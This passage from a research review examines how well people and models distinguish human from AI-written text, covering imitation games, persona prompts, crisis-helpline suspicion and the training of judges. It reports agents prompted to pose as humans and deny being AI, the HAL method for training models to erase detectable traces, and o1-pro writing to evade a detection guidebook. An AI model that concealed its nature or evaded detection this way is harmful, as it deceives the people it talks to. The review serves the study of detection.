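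Their short stories came from the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to study how well people understand what others are thinking. Both answers in each pair were correct, and nobody had told the models to write like people. Each of the 3,824 judges gave one verdict. Half had to pick the human's answer and the other half the machine's.

Each pair contained one human answer and one machine answer, so finding the human and finding the machine are logically the same task. Judges still did better when they looked for the machine, particularly against GPT-5.

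| Task | Against GPT-4 | Against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the machine's answer | d′ 1.36 (about 78% right) | d′ 0.77 (about 66% right) |
| Find the human's answer | d′ 1.10 (about 73% right) | d′ 0.27 (about 56% right) |

The percentages are estimates. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers from only eight verdicts per task, with a correction for small numbers, and averaged the results. This gives somewhat lower scores than pooling all the verdicts would.

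The regression that measured encoding used 12 features of the answers. Its accuracy fell from 98% against GPT-4 to 93% against GPT-5. The cues weakened more than this drop suggests, because small changes in accuracy near 100% can reflect large changes in how well the cues separate human from machine answers. The error rate rose from 1.7% to 7.5%, and the separation shrank by about a third on a scale comparable to d′. Judges' performance fell further, with d′ dropping by 43% when they looked for the machine and by 75% when they looked for the human.

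### Outdated beliefs about length and dashes

The main sign that an answer came from GPT-4 was that it was longer than a person's. GPT-4's answers also contained more redundancy and fewer typos. Judges correctly treated length as a sign of the machine. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer than people's, and the best signs of the machine were instead dense punctuation and a lack of typos. Judges made little use of either and continued to rely on length.

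Zhao and colleagues summarise this with two numbers. They treat the weights in each regression as a list and measure how similar the two lists are:

alignment = (a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub> + …) / (|a| × |b|).

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared a weights, and |b| is the same for b. Alignment is 1 if the judge weighs every feature in the right proportion, and −1 if the proportions are right but the judge reads every feature backwards. The second number, overlap, uses the same formula but ignores the signs of the weights. It measures whether judges look at the informative features, even if they misread them.

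In an invented example with two features, the weights for "machine" are 0.1 for length and −0.9 for typos, so a lack of typos is the better sign of a machine. A judge with an outdated idea of machines uses weights of 0.8 for length and −0.2 for typos. Both of the judge's weights have the right sign, but alignment is only 0.35. If the judge instead took typos as a sign of a machine, with a weight of +0.2, alignment would be −0.13, while overlap would still be 0.35.

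In the experiment, the human judges' alignment fell from 0.78 against GPT-4 to 0.62 against GPT-5 when they looked for the machine, and from 0.70 to 0.35 when they looked for the human.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges learned what AI writing looks like from older models and failed to update their beliefs. Their data on chatbot use partly support this. Among judges looking for GPT-5's answer, those who used chatbots at least a few times a week had a higher d′ than the rest. These frequent users also considered punctuation and typos, and did not rely on length in the outdated way. But they had no such advantage when looking for the human's answer, or in either task against GPT-4. People also choose how much to use chatbots, so frequent users may have differed from the rest in other ways.

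Judges may also have done worse because the remaining cues were harder to notice. Anyone can easily see that one answer is twice as long as another, but few readers notice how many commas an answer has per hundred words. Even judges with up-to-date beliefs might have struggled with such cues. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some judges what to look for and measuring how much they improved.

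Beliefs about length seem to have changed over time. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, done before most people had used ChatGPT, judges took longer profiles as a sign of a person. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) reports that members of the public were more likely to attribute longer texts to AI, whether or not AI had written them. The two studies used kinds of text too different to prove a trend, but experience with wordy chatbots would explain one.

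Another popular cue, the em dash, is unreliable for a different reason. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared twelve models and found that how often a model uses em dashes depends on how the company trained it. Meta's Llama used none, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still used about seven per thousand words in long texts when explicitly told to avoid them. An em dash can therefore help judges detect some models but not others.

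In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers tried to tell machine translations of fiction from human ones. In ten cases they relied on common ideas about AI writing, such as that it uses a lot of em dashes or avoids swearing, and they were right in five. Specific faults in the text, such as confusing paragraph breaks or overly literal phrases, were more helpful. The study included only 30 guesses, too few to measure precisely how accurate any of these cues is.

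### GPT models as judges, and how they explain themselves

Zhao and colleagues gave the same two tasks to the models. GPT-4 judged pairs that included answers from its own generation of models. Its preference for longer answers put it below chance at finding the human but helped it find the machine (d′ 0.79). GPT-5 judged pairs that included GPT-5's answers and reached d′ values of 2.09 and 2.01 on the two tasks, far above the human judges. It was right roughly nine times in ten, and its alignment was 0.92 in both tasks.

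This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 is a better judge than GPT-4, because the judge and the texts changed together. GPT-5 may be particularly good at recognising its own style, and the experiment didn't test it on GPT-4's answers. Models can also do poorly on chat messages. In a pilot study reported in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged short German messages. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the machine messages in the style of a private group chat. None of the four recognised more than 16% of the machine messages as AI. Much of this was due to a strong bias towards answering "human", since the larger models' confidence ratings still separated the two kinds of message to some extent. In six families of openly available models, Laubrock found that information distinguishing human from AI texts was present inside the models, but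 their answers often ranked the human texts as more machine-like.

For meta-readout, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to record which features each judge mentioned and what the judge took them to mean. Two researchers checked a tenth of the explanations and mostly agreed with its results. The alignment formula then compares the explanations with the judges' actual choices.

Human judges' explanations matched their choices fairly well in the experiment with GPT-4, with an alignment of 0.64 when they looked for the machine and 0.62 when they looked for the human. When GPT-5 was the judge, alignment was only 0.30 in both tasks. Its explanations usually named features that had influenced its choices, but they got the direction of some wrong. For example, they listed an analytical tone and greater detail as signs of AI, while its choices treated both as signs of a person. Someone who used these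 explanations to learn to spot AI writing would learn some rules that are the opposite of what worked for GPT-5.

People did not always know what had guided them either. When they looked for GPT-5's answer, the match between the features they mentioned and the features that predicted their choices was no better than chance. Even where the match was good, many judges may have been wrong about what guided them. Each judge gave one verdict and one explanation, and the alignment score compares the typical explanation with the typical choice.

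The same caution applies to lists of cues from AI systems. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) collected the reasons that two recent models gave in 9,728 judgements of written documents. The cues the models associated with people included precise, interconnected facts and practical, specific remedies, which agrees with earlier research. According to the paper, however, its catalogue shows which cues the models cited, not how reliable those cues are.

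### Why typos can point either way

The findings about typos seem to conflict. In the experiments with profiles and story answers, people made more mistakes than the models, so mistakes were a valid sign of a person. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) notes that perfect spelling also often gave away older programs in the contests of 2008 and 2012. But judges in live trials who trusted casual, imperfect writing were often wrong, most clearly in the Finnish trial.

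The difference is mainly in the instructions the models received. By default, a chatbot spells correctly and avoids slang, so a typo or an "ngl" ("not gonna lie") suggests a person. A chatbot told to imitate a person produces the same features because its prompt calls for them. The persona prompt from the 2026 three-party trial is printed in its preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). It forbids full stops at the ends of sentences and apostrophes in contractions, limits most replies to under five words, and recommends slang such as "fr" and "ngl", though not in every other word. A prompt in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) calls for occasional typos, self-corrections and informal punctuation.

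An invented example shows how the prompt can reverse what a typo indicates. Suppose 30% of people make at least one typo in a short chat. A model writing in its own manner does so in 2% of chats, and a model with a persona prompt does so in 50%. Half of all witnesses are people, and the judge says "human" whenever there is a typo and "machine" whenever there isn't.

| Machines the judge meets | Chance that a witness with a typo is human | Judge's accuracy |
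|---|---|---|
| All write in their own manner | 94% | 64% |
| All have the persona prompt | 38% | 40% |
| Half of each | 54% | 52% |

In the example, the judge's rule goes from useful to worse than guessing only because the machines change, while the people and the judge behave the same way throughout. When both kinds of machine are equally common, the judge learns almost nothing from a typo. The cue is therefore least useful to someone who doesn't know whether a machine would be trying to pass as human.

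What mistakes reveal depends on whether machines make them more or less often than people, and imitating human writing doesn't always change that. The models in the experiments of Jakesch and colleagues learned to write profiles from real ones, mistakes included, but they copied the content more completely than the mistakes. Readers found grammatical problems in 14.8% of the models' profiles, compared with 19.6% of people's.

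As in the live trials, judges disagreed about how to read mistakes. When Jakesch and colleagues asked for explanations, 7% of the reasons treated errors as a sign of AI and 5% as a sign of a person. According to *Beyond Words* (2025), most earlier studies of chatbots found that typing errors made them seem less human, possibly because users of a customer service chatbot expect a program and see an error as a malfunction, while a judge chatting with a stranger may see the same error as an ordinary typo.

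### Training a model on the cues

A persona prompt depends on someone's idea of how people write. With enough transcripts, researchers can instead measure which traits distinguish people from machines and train a model to show more of the human ones. *HAL* ("Human Aligning LLMs"; Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) presents a method for doing this, intended to create more lifelike characters for uses such as training doctors to talk to patients.

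Hasan and colleagues started with transcripts from the three-party games of Jones and Bergen, keeping the 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words. GPT-5 read both conversations in each game, guessed which witness was human and gave reasons. Its guesses were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the original judges. Hasan and colleagues grouped its 2,735 reasons and condensed them into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style". GPT-5 then rated each witness from 1 to 5 on every statement, and a logistic regression predicted from the ratings whether the witness was human. The regression was right 77% of the time, even though it used the ratings of only one witness at a time. It did almost as well with only the 16 most influential statements.

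Some of the weights are below. A positive weight means that the trait pointed to a person, with the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies without over-explaining | 1.37 |
| Small typos, uneven punctuation and informal grammar | 0.71 |
| Lower-case texting style | 0.47 |
| Admits not knowing something | 0.12 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| Casual, playful humour | −0.31 |
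| Niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Each additional point for brevity roughly quadruples the odds that the witness is human, and each point for typos doubles them. Slang and humour make a machine more likely, as expected, since many of the machines were told to use both. Typos and lower case are harder to explain, because the persona prompt also encouraged careless punctuation and very short replies. One reason is that the games included ELIZA and models without a persona. Removing short conversations probably also excluded many games in which the persona gave very short replies. The prompt may also have produced the wrong kind of carelessness, such as never using a full stop, when people are inconsistent. Hasan and colleagues did not calculate separate weights for models with and without the persona, which would have shown whether the typo cue reversed.

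The weighted sum of the 16 ratings gives each conversation a single score for how human it seems. To train models on this score, Hasan and colleagues had eight language models write 12,600 conversations between an invented patient and a doctor. They scored the conversations and formed 7,175 pairs in which one conversation scored clearly higher than the other. They then used direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model to write more like the preferred example in each pair and less like the other. Training seven models of different sizes took 48.5 hours of computing time on specialised chips, which is little by the standards of the field.

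In the evaluation, 69 people played the doctor, chatted with two chatbots side by side and rated which seemed more human. The three models were a trained version of Qwen2.5-14B (a fairly small open model), the original Qwen2.5-14B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The trained version won 61.8% of its comparisons, the original 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%, with ties and hesitant answers counting as partial wins. The gain over the original is modest and, with only about 200 comparisons per model, uncertain. No person took part as a witness, so the experiment was not an imitation game and does not show that anyone would mistake the trained chatbot for a person.

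Hasan and colleagues trained on traits that actually separated people from machines, whereas Jakesch and colleagues chose profiles that matched what judges believed about people, whether or not the beliefs were true. A machine that exploits false beliefs can fool people while remaining easy for software to detect. It may even leave new traces, because if it mentions family more often than people do, family words become a valid sign of a machine. Hasan and colleagues' method would instead tend to remove the evidence that a well-informed judge or a classifier relies on. They acknowledge that others could use it for deception or impersonation and that they have no direct way to prevent this. They have published the code and their best trained models.

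Training of this kind can also overshoot. Brevity, the trait with the largest weight, changed most, and the trained model's scores on several traits, including brevity, became much more uniform. People vary in how much they write, so judges could eventually become suspicious of a witness whose replies are always short and casual.

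## Judging without a warning that a machine may be present

In an imitation game, judges know from the start that they may be talking to a machine. People who meet strangers online usually get no such warning and may never wonder whether a stranger is human. Researchers who study lying draw a similar distinction between people asked to spot lies and people who just hear one.

### Truth-default theory

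In his truth-default theory, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe what others tell them unless something arouses their suspicion, such as an obvious motive for lying or a researcher's question about honesty. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, describes the default as a state in which the possibility of deception doesn't come to mind. People in that state accept true and false statements alike.

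The default differs from the "truth bias" that appears once people are asked to judge. In hundreds of experiments, participants judged whether statements were true or false. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that they were right 54% of the time on average and believed more often than they doubted, even though they knew that some statements were lies. On his website, he recalls first seeing this as a graduate student, when even participants who had been made highly suspicious tended to believe. He then blamed lazy thinking, but now considers the bias useful. Communication would break down if people had to check everything they heard, and most people are honest most of the time. If two statements in a hundred are lies, someone who believes everything is right 98% of the time.

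Levine's theory is about judging whether a statement is true, not whether its author is human, but one of his examples comes close to the second question. Psychologists often have assistants pose as fellow participants, and according to Levine, real participants almost never suspect it. Their accuracy is near zero rather than 54%, because nobody has asked them to look for an impostor.

Yan and colleagues extend the idea to machines, suggesting that people assume a partner is human if the partner writes fluently and responds to what others say. This assumption used to be safe because no program could keep up such a conversation for long. An imitation game removes the assumption because its instructions lead judges to suspect that a partner may be a machine.

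### Is belief a default or a guess?

The psychologist Chris Street argues in *ALIED* (2015) that people combine what they notice about a statement with what they know about the situation, rather than starting from a fixed default. When the statement offers few clues, they rely on the situation, and since most people are honest, they usually guess "true". He predicts that they will guess "lie" where they expect lies. Street cites research in which police officers did so, and other work in which people judged statements to be lies as quickly as they judged them to be true, but Levine says that he has never found a leaning towards "lie" in his own data.

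Street also objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended. If someone disbelieves a statement, a defender of the theory can always call whatever came before it a trigger, which makes the theory hard to test.

If people presume a partner is human because they think machines are rare, the presumption should weaken as they hear more about chatbots, even if nothing odd happens in the conversation. On Levine's account, by contrast, they should keep believing the partner is human until something makes them doubt it.

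### Undisclosed AI teammates

Yan and colleagues tested how well people identify machines that nobody has told them about. They recruited 905 people through Prolific and kept 786 after excluding incomplete sessions and failed matches. Participants worked in 471 groups of three people, two people and one AI agent, or one person and two agents. Each group had ten minutes to discuss a task by text. The task was to rank supplies after a plane crash in winter, decide whether a self-driving car should save its passenger or ten pedestrians, or invent a film plot.

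Participants knew they would work with others online, but not that some might be AI. Everyone appeared under a neutral name such as Kevin or Bob. The AI agents were prompted to write messages of at most 20 words, use casual language, make occasional mistakes, and reply with something like "lol, nope, just me here" if anyone asked whether they were AI. Some agents were supportive, while others were contrarian and dismissed suggestions.

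After the discussion, each participant judged two teammates, which produced 1,572 verdicts.

| Teammate | Judged "AI" | Judged "human" | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 685 AI agents | 217 (32%) | 358 (52%) | 110 (16%) |
| 887 people | 245 (28%) | 495 (56%) | 147 (17%) |

The overall d′ of 0.117 has a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.257, so participants had at most a slight ability to spot the agents. They did no better when a group contained both a person and an agent to compare, and no task produced a d′ clearly above zero. Participants did notice how the agents behaved, rating supportive agents as more trustworthy than contrarian ones (5.6 against 4.9 out of 7), but they were no better at recognising either kind as AI.

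They also rated the agents slightly less human than the people, 5.1 against 5.4 out of 7. The difference is statistically significant but only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants may therefore have sensed a difference too weak to show up clearly in their verdicts.

Yan and colleagues also looked for people who did better than the rest. They calculated a d′ for each participant and found no link between that score and knowledge of AI, personality, age, gender, education, employment or region. Two verdicts per person are too few to support their conclusion that performance was uniformly poor. With one agent and one human teammate, a participant's score could take only three values. The average also includes people from all-human groups, who had no agent to find. The results rule out a large group of excellent judges, but a few good ones could have gone unnoticed.

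### Conversational manner and reply speed

Yan and colleagues used paired regressions, as Jakesch and colleagues had for online profiles, to compare the cues that swayed participants with those that distinguished the agents from people. The table shows their results converted to odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in each feature. The right-hand column covers only groups of two people and one agent.

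| Feature of a teammate's messages | Participant answered "AI" | Teammate was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 0.79 | 10.8 |
| Longer wait before replying | 0.81 | no clear link |
| Positive tone | no clear link | 3.1 |
| Varied vocabulary | no clear link | 1.5 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | no clear link | 0.25 |

Participants took conversational wording as a sign of a person, although it was the strongest sign of an agent. The size of the link between this wording and agents is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 36, but its direction is clear. The link probably arose because the agents' prompts required casual, conversational language in at least 90% of messages, while the people in the groups had no such instruction.

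Participants were also suspicious of fast replies, although reply speed did not help distinguish agents from people in the mixed groups. Across all groups, the agents were slower than people when other features were held constant. The software checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted a message after only half of those checks.

The features in the table had little influence on the verdicts overall. A model using all the measured features predicted whether a participant would answer "AI" or "human" barely better than chance. But a computer using the same features picked out the agent in 95% of 149 mixed groups, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. It succeeded in 97% without timing information.

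The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because the classifier had trained on agents with the same prompts. In this test it also always chose one AI from three teammates, while participants didn't know how many agents to expect.

### When the question itself raises suspicion

Participants in this experiment were unsuspecting only until the discussion ended, when the researchers asked them to rate how human each teammate was and to choose between "human", "AI" and "not sure". In Levine's terms, those questions are a trigger. The film task may have been another, since the plot had to be about artificial general intelligence. The experiment therefore measures what people conclude when they look back on a conversation they had no reason to distrust, not how many would have suspected anything if nobody had asked.

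Participants labelled 28% of the people as AI, which suggests that the question had a strong effect. The figure was almost the same, at 29%, in the imitation games of Rathi and colleagues, where students expected machines.

People seem much less likely to suspect a machine when nobody asks them whether they are talking to one. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients of an Indian crisis helpline and its counsellors, who were all human. They used a language model to find conversations in which clients suspected they were talking to AI, and it identified 1,157 (1.5%). More clients may have had doubts without saying so, and some who did express doubts may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many of the chats.

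The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025, although the counsellors were human throughout. This fits Street's account, in which people adjust their guesses as they come to expect more machines. Levine could reply that news about chatbots acted as a trigger, but Street objects to that kind of flexibility.

Video doesn't always raise suspicion either. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), researchers had people hold video calls with an undisclosed AI, then told them and asked how long they had taken to realise it. Some said less than ten seconds and mentioned the face or the delay, while others had never realised. Because participants already knew they had spoken to an AI when they answered, some may have reported noticing it earlier than they did.

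### How often an accusation is right

How likely a suspicion is to be right depends on how common machines are. The students who questioned witnesses in the games of Rathi and colleagues caught 60% of machines and wrongly accused 29% of people. If an equally accurate judge met 1,000 strangers, the results would depend on how many of them were machines, as follows.

| Share of machines | Machines caught | People wrongly accused | Accusations that are right |
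|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 of 500 | 145 of 500 | 67% |
| 20% | 120 of 200 | 232 of 800 | 34% |
| 5% | 30 of 50 | 276 of 950 | 10% |
| 1% | 6 of 10 | 287 of 990 | 2% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row. Accusations become less reliable because there are more people to accuse by mistake. The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds of a machine after an accusation = odds before × (share of machines caught / share of people accused).

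Here the last term is 60/29, or about 2.1, so an accusation roughly doubles the odds that the partner is a machine. If machines make up 5% of partners, an accusation raises the probability from 5% to about 10%. With the rates from the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the term is only 1.15, and the probability would rise to 5.7%.

Even 2.1 may be too high, because the students' opponents included ELIZA and language models with weak prompts. The students judged GPT-4o with the informal persona to be a machine only 23% of the time, less often than they judged real people to be machines. If every machine were that convincing, a partner judged to be a machine would be slightly less likely to be one than a partner chosen at random.

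### More suspicion without more sensitivity

In signal detection terms, someone who decides to be more suspicious of chatbots lowers their threshold for saying "machine", but their d′ stays the same. The next table assumes 50 machines among 1,000 partners. Its first three judges have the students' d′ of about 0.8 and differ only in how readily they say "machine".

| Judge | Machines missed | People wrongly accused | Accusations that are right |
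|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 10 | 475 | 8% |
| As suspicious as the students | 20 | 276 | 10% |
| Trusting | 40 | 48 | 17% |
| Trusting, but with a d′ of 2 | 18 | 48 | 40% |

A judge who goes from the students' level of suspicion to the highest level catches ten more machines but also mistakes about 200 more people for machines. The judge in the last row catches more machines than the trusting judge above without mistaking any more people for machines, which requires better sensitivity.

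In this example, a judge who never accuses anyone makes 50 errors, while a judge like the students makes 296, which is the argument for Levine's default. But this count weights all errors equally, and missing a machine can do far more harm than offending a person. At this base rate, acting on the students' accusations reduces total harm only if a missed machine does more than about nine times as much harm as a false accusation.

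### False accusations outside contests

A person mistaken for a machine in a contest loses nothing, but the same mistake can matter elsewhere. *RealityTest* (2026) lists Reddit posts about such mistakes, including one from a user of the dating app Bumble whose match took them for an AI bot and stopped replying.

Shah and colleagues report that helpline clients became suspicious when counsellors didn't answer their questions directly, repeated themselves, sounded impersonal or took a long time to reply. A busy counsellor who handles several chats and works from a standard script will do all of these things. Participants in the study by Yan and colleagues, by contrast, distrusted fast replies.

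Of the 1,157 suspicious clients, 250 said explicitly that they wanted a human, and some pleaded with the counsellor not to lie. Clients also described AI as untrustworthy or lacking empathy. Even a mistaken belief that the counsellor is a machine could lead someone in a crisis to stop talking.

Counsellors offered reassurance in 975 of these conversations. Afterwards, 55% of the clients seemed less suspicious and another 28% moved on. In the other 182, the counsellor returned to the client's problem without addressing the doubt, and 52% of those clients kept asking, left or became frustrated. Shah and colleagues conclude that reassurance works better, though counsellors may have been more willing to reassure clients who were easier to convince. Reassurance also doesn't prove that the counsellor is human, because a chatbot can deny being a chatbot.

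On social media, many accusations of being a bot are insults rather than attempts to identify a machine. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) used a language model to find more than nine million English replies on Twitter, sent between 2007 and 2022, in which one user accused another of being a bot. These accusations became much more common around 2017. The researchers found that people had come to use "bot" mainly to deny an opponent's humanity, and they warn against treating accusations as evidence that an account is automated.

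Suspicion may be more sincere when people act on it privately. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed the logs of Botometer, a free service that estimated how likely a Twitter account was to be automated. After removing bulk searches, he counted about 1.2 million checks of 835,000 accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. The typical checked account was almost four years old, about twice the age of a typical active account. Names ending in a long string of digits, which many people take as a sign of a bot, were hardly more common among checked accounts than among others (9.6% against 8.8%). Political, promotional and cryptocurrency content was much more common among checked accounts.

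This suggests that people suspect accounts for what they promote rather than for how automated they look. But Elmas notes that Botometer users may come across more political accounts. Among accounts that at least five people checked on the same day, those that mostly wrote replies tended to have lower bot scores than those that mostly reposted others' messages. Elmas takes this as a hint that when many people check an account they are arguing with, it usually belongs to a person. However, the median score was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is inconclusive.

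Shared suspicion was somewhat informative. Twitter, now X, had suspended 22% of the accounts that at least five people had checked on one day, compared with an estimated 13% of all checked accounts. The difference remained after Elmas allowed for bot scores, followers and political content. But platforms suspend accounts for many reasons, and people who check an account may also report it, so a suspension doesn't prove the suspicion was right.

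### Whether a warning helps

A warning could make people better at telling machines from humans, or just more likely to call anyone a machine. Research on lying mostly points to the second effect. According to Levine, people warned about deception recognise more lies but also disbelieve more true statements, and the gains and losses cancel out.

Some experiments suggest that distrust can make people worse at judging honesty. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, put participants in a trusting or distrustful frame of mind before they judged other people's honesty. The distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. The researchers attribute this partly to false beliefs about how liars behave, such as the belief that they avoid eye contact. Levine doubts this explanation because cues like eye contact are nearly worthless.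 Relying on them should reduce accuracy to chance, and only strongly misleading cues could push it far below that. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, stand by their finding that distrust made people worse at judging both truths and lies.

Levine's objection may hold for lies, but it is weaker for chatbots, because some of the cues people rely on mislead them. Conversational wording misled people in the experiment with AI teammates, as colloquial Finnish had in the trial at Tampere. A warning that only makes people pay more attention to style could therefore leave them less accurate than chance.

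A warning might help more if it changed what people did during the conversation. Levine argues that in everyday life people catch lies by checking facts, considering motives and drawing on what they already know, rather than by watching how someone behaves. A participant who expected an AI teammate could have asked a question with a checkable answer. Without a warning, most had no reason to think of doing so until the chat was over. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a warning might have changed their results, but they had no warned group. Warning a random half of the participants before the discussion would show whether a warning raises d′ or only makes people accuse more of their teammates.

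## Whether experience, training or an AI judge does better

Most trials with conversations have found that people who use chatbots every day have no advantage in recognising them. Rathi and colleagues asked the 50 students who read their transcripts how much they knew about language models, how often they used them and how intelligent they thought the models were. Neither these answers nor the students' estimates of how well they had done predicted accuracy. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) report in *Inverse Turing Bench* that the three-party study of 2026 also found no consistent relationship between accuracy and age, knowledge of language models or chatbot use. Yan and colleagues found the same in their experiment with undisclosed AI teammates.

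These trials could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each participant in the three-party study judged only four games, and someone who is right 60% of the time will get two or fewer right about half the time. Rathi and colleagues measured each reader's accuracy much more precisely, using 50 transcripts, but 50 readers are too few to reliably detect a correlation weaker than about 0.4.

AI expertise does seem to help in some samples. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues asked 1,916 people to judge whether captions, conversations and other responses came from people or machines. The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports no significant differences by gender or education in the language tasks. But 33 AI experts recognised more of the machines' responses than other judges did, without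 doing significantly worse on people's responses, which suggests they were better at telling the two apart and not just more inclined to answer "machine".

In the speech trial *Human or Machine?*, the participants most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. Younger participants also did better, and they probably use AI more, so the effects of age and familiarity are hard to separate. All the speech systems passed significantly less than half the time, which means that there were detectable differences for experienced listeners to notice. Experience may help less against a chatbot with a good persona prompt, which leaves fewer obvious signs.

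### Frequent users and AI-written articles

Experience made a far bigger difference in a study of written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $2 per article. The articles were non-fiction of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. For each article, the readers judged whether a person or a model had written it, rated their confidence and explained their judgment in a paragraph, but they were never told whether they were right.

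One of the first five readers, who edited AI-written text every day, did almost perfectly. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did about as well. The table compares these five "experts" with the four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing.

| First set of 60 articles | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised | 57% | 93% |
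| Human articles wrongly called AI | 52% | 3% |
| d′, calculated from these rates | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The non-experts were nearly as confident as the experts, although their accuracy was close to chance. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts also thought that people write more grammatically than AI does, but the opposite is true.

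The experts then judged four more sets of 60 articles, each with a different kind of AI text. For the last set, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would evade detection by a reader who followed the guidebook. They also tried GPT-4o as a judge. The version shown here did not use the guidebook.

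| AI articles written by | Recognised by the average expert | By a majority of the experts | By GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 97% | 57% |
| o1-pro with the guidebook | 74% | 100% | 7% |

The majority vote of the five experts was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, an AI article it judged to be human. The averages fall in the last two rows mainly because of one expert, who recognised 87% to 100% of the AI articles in the first three sets, but only 17% of o1-pro's and none of those written with the guidebook. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, a mistake that judges also make in chats. The other four experts didn't make it, so the majority vote stayed accurate.

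Five experts are a small group, but the four chosen for their background are unlikely to have all done this well by luck. It is less clear whether using ChatGPT gave them the skill. They used it for work such as editing and copywriting, and people who edit for a living may read more closely than others.

### Whether the skill carries over to chats

Much of what the experts noticed is missing from a short chat. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and the style of quotations in 22%. When a persona prompt keeps most of a model's replies under five words, the replies contain no quotations and have little room for formulaic sentences or overused words.

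Length matters even if each sentence is equally revealing. In an invented example where each sentence gives a reader an independent hint with a d′ of 0.3, *n* sentences together give a d′ of 0.3 × √*n*. An article of 40 sentences gives about 1.9, enough for an unbiased reader to be right 83% of the time. A chat with four sentences from the witness gives 0.6, enough to be right 62% of the time. Sentences by the same author are not really independent, so extra length helps less than this. But the same reader could still, with the same skill, be an excellent judge of articles and a mediocre judge of chats.

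The trials with chats may also have measured the wrong kind of experience. They recorded how often people used chatbots. Some of the non-experts in the article study also used chatbots, but not for writing. Months of correcting AI-written text might prepare people better for an imitation game than months of asking a chatbot for recipes. Nobody seems to have tested this by having people with that editing experience question a model with a persona prompt.

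### Feedback and practice

Practice without feedback seems to improve accuracy little. The students in the experiment by Rathi and colleagues were no more accurate at the end of their 50 transcripts than at the beginning.

Experiments in training judges have had mixed results. In an early one using GPT-3 texts, some participants received instructions about useful and misleading cues, while others saw labelled examples with explanations. Milička, Marklová and colleagues note in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) that only the examples had a significant effect. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), accuracy rose only to about 55%. Jakesch and colleagues found no benefit from feedback on a dozen online profiles.

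Milička and colleagues had more success. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of texts, each about 100 words long. One text in each pair was GPT-4o's continuation of the first 500 words of a human text, and the other was the original author's. Participants had to tell which was which. Those who learned after each pair whether they were right became significantly more accurate. They also became better at judging when they might be wrong, whereas participants without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Milička and colleagues attribute the gain partly to feedback correcting participants' initial wrong ideas about how rigid and readable AI text is.

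The texts probably made learning easier. Milička and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely next word and often leads to repetition. In their published example, one text (presumably the model's) has a mushroom expert declare love for mushrooms, then for their smell, shape and colours, in sentence after sentence that begins the same way. A reader who has seen two or three such passages knows what to look for. The researchers also measured improvement while participants were still receiving feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have remembered a week later.

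Zhang and colleagues had judges practise with feedback and then take a test without it. Accuracy in the language tasks rose slightly, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The practice was short, and the machines included several models that wrote in different ways, so judges had no single style to learn.

*Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) offers the best sign that skill at spotting AI can last. Middle-school students played live group games in which they tried to find an AI among the players. Their odds of identifying it rose by about 21% with each round, perhaps partly because they had seen more of the same player. On a second day they needed fewer rounds. The paper attributes this to the students remembering strategies for spotting the AI, because they increasingly tried to exploit its limitations. Using such strategies is different from recognising a style, and it requires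 being able to ask questions.

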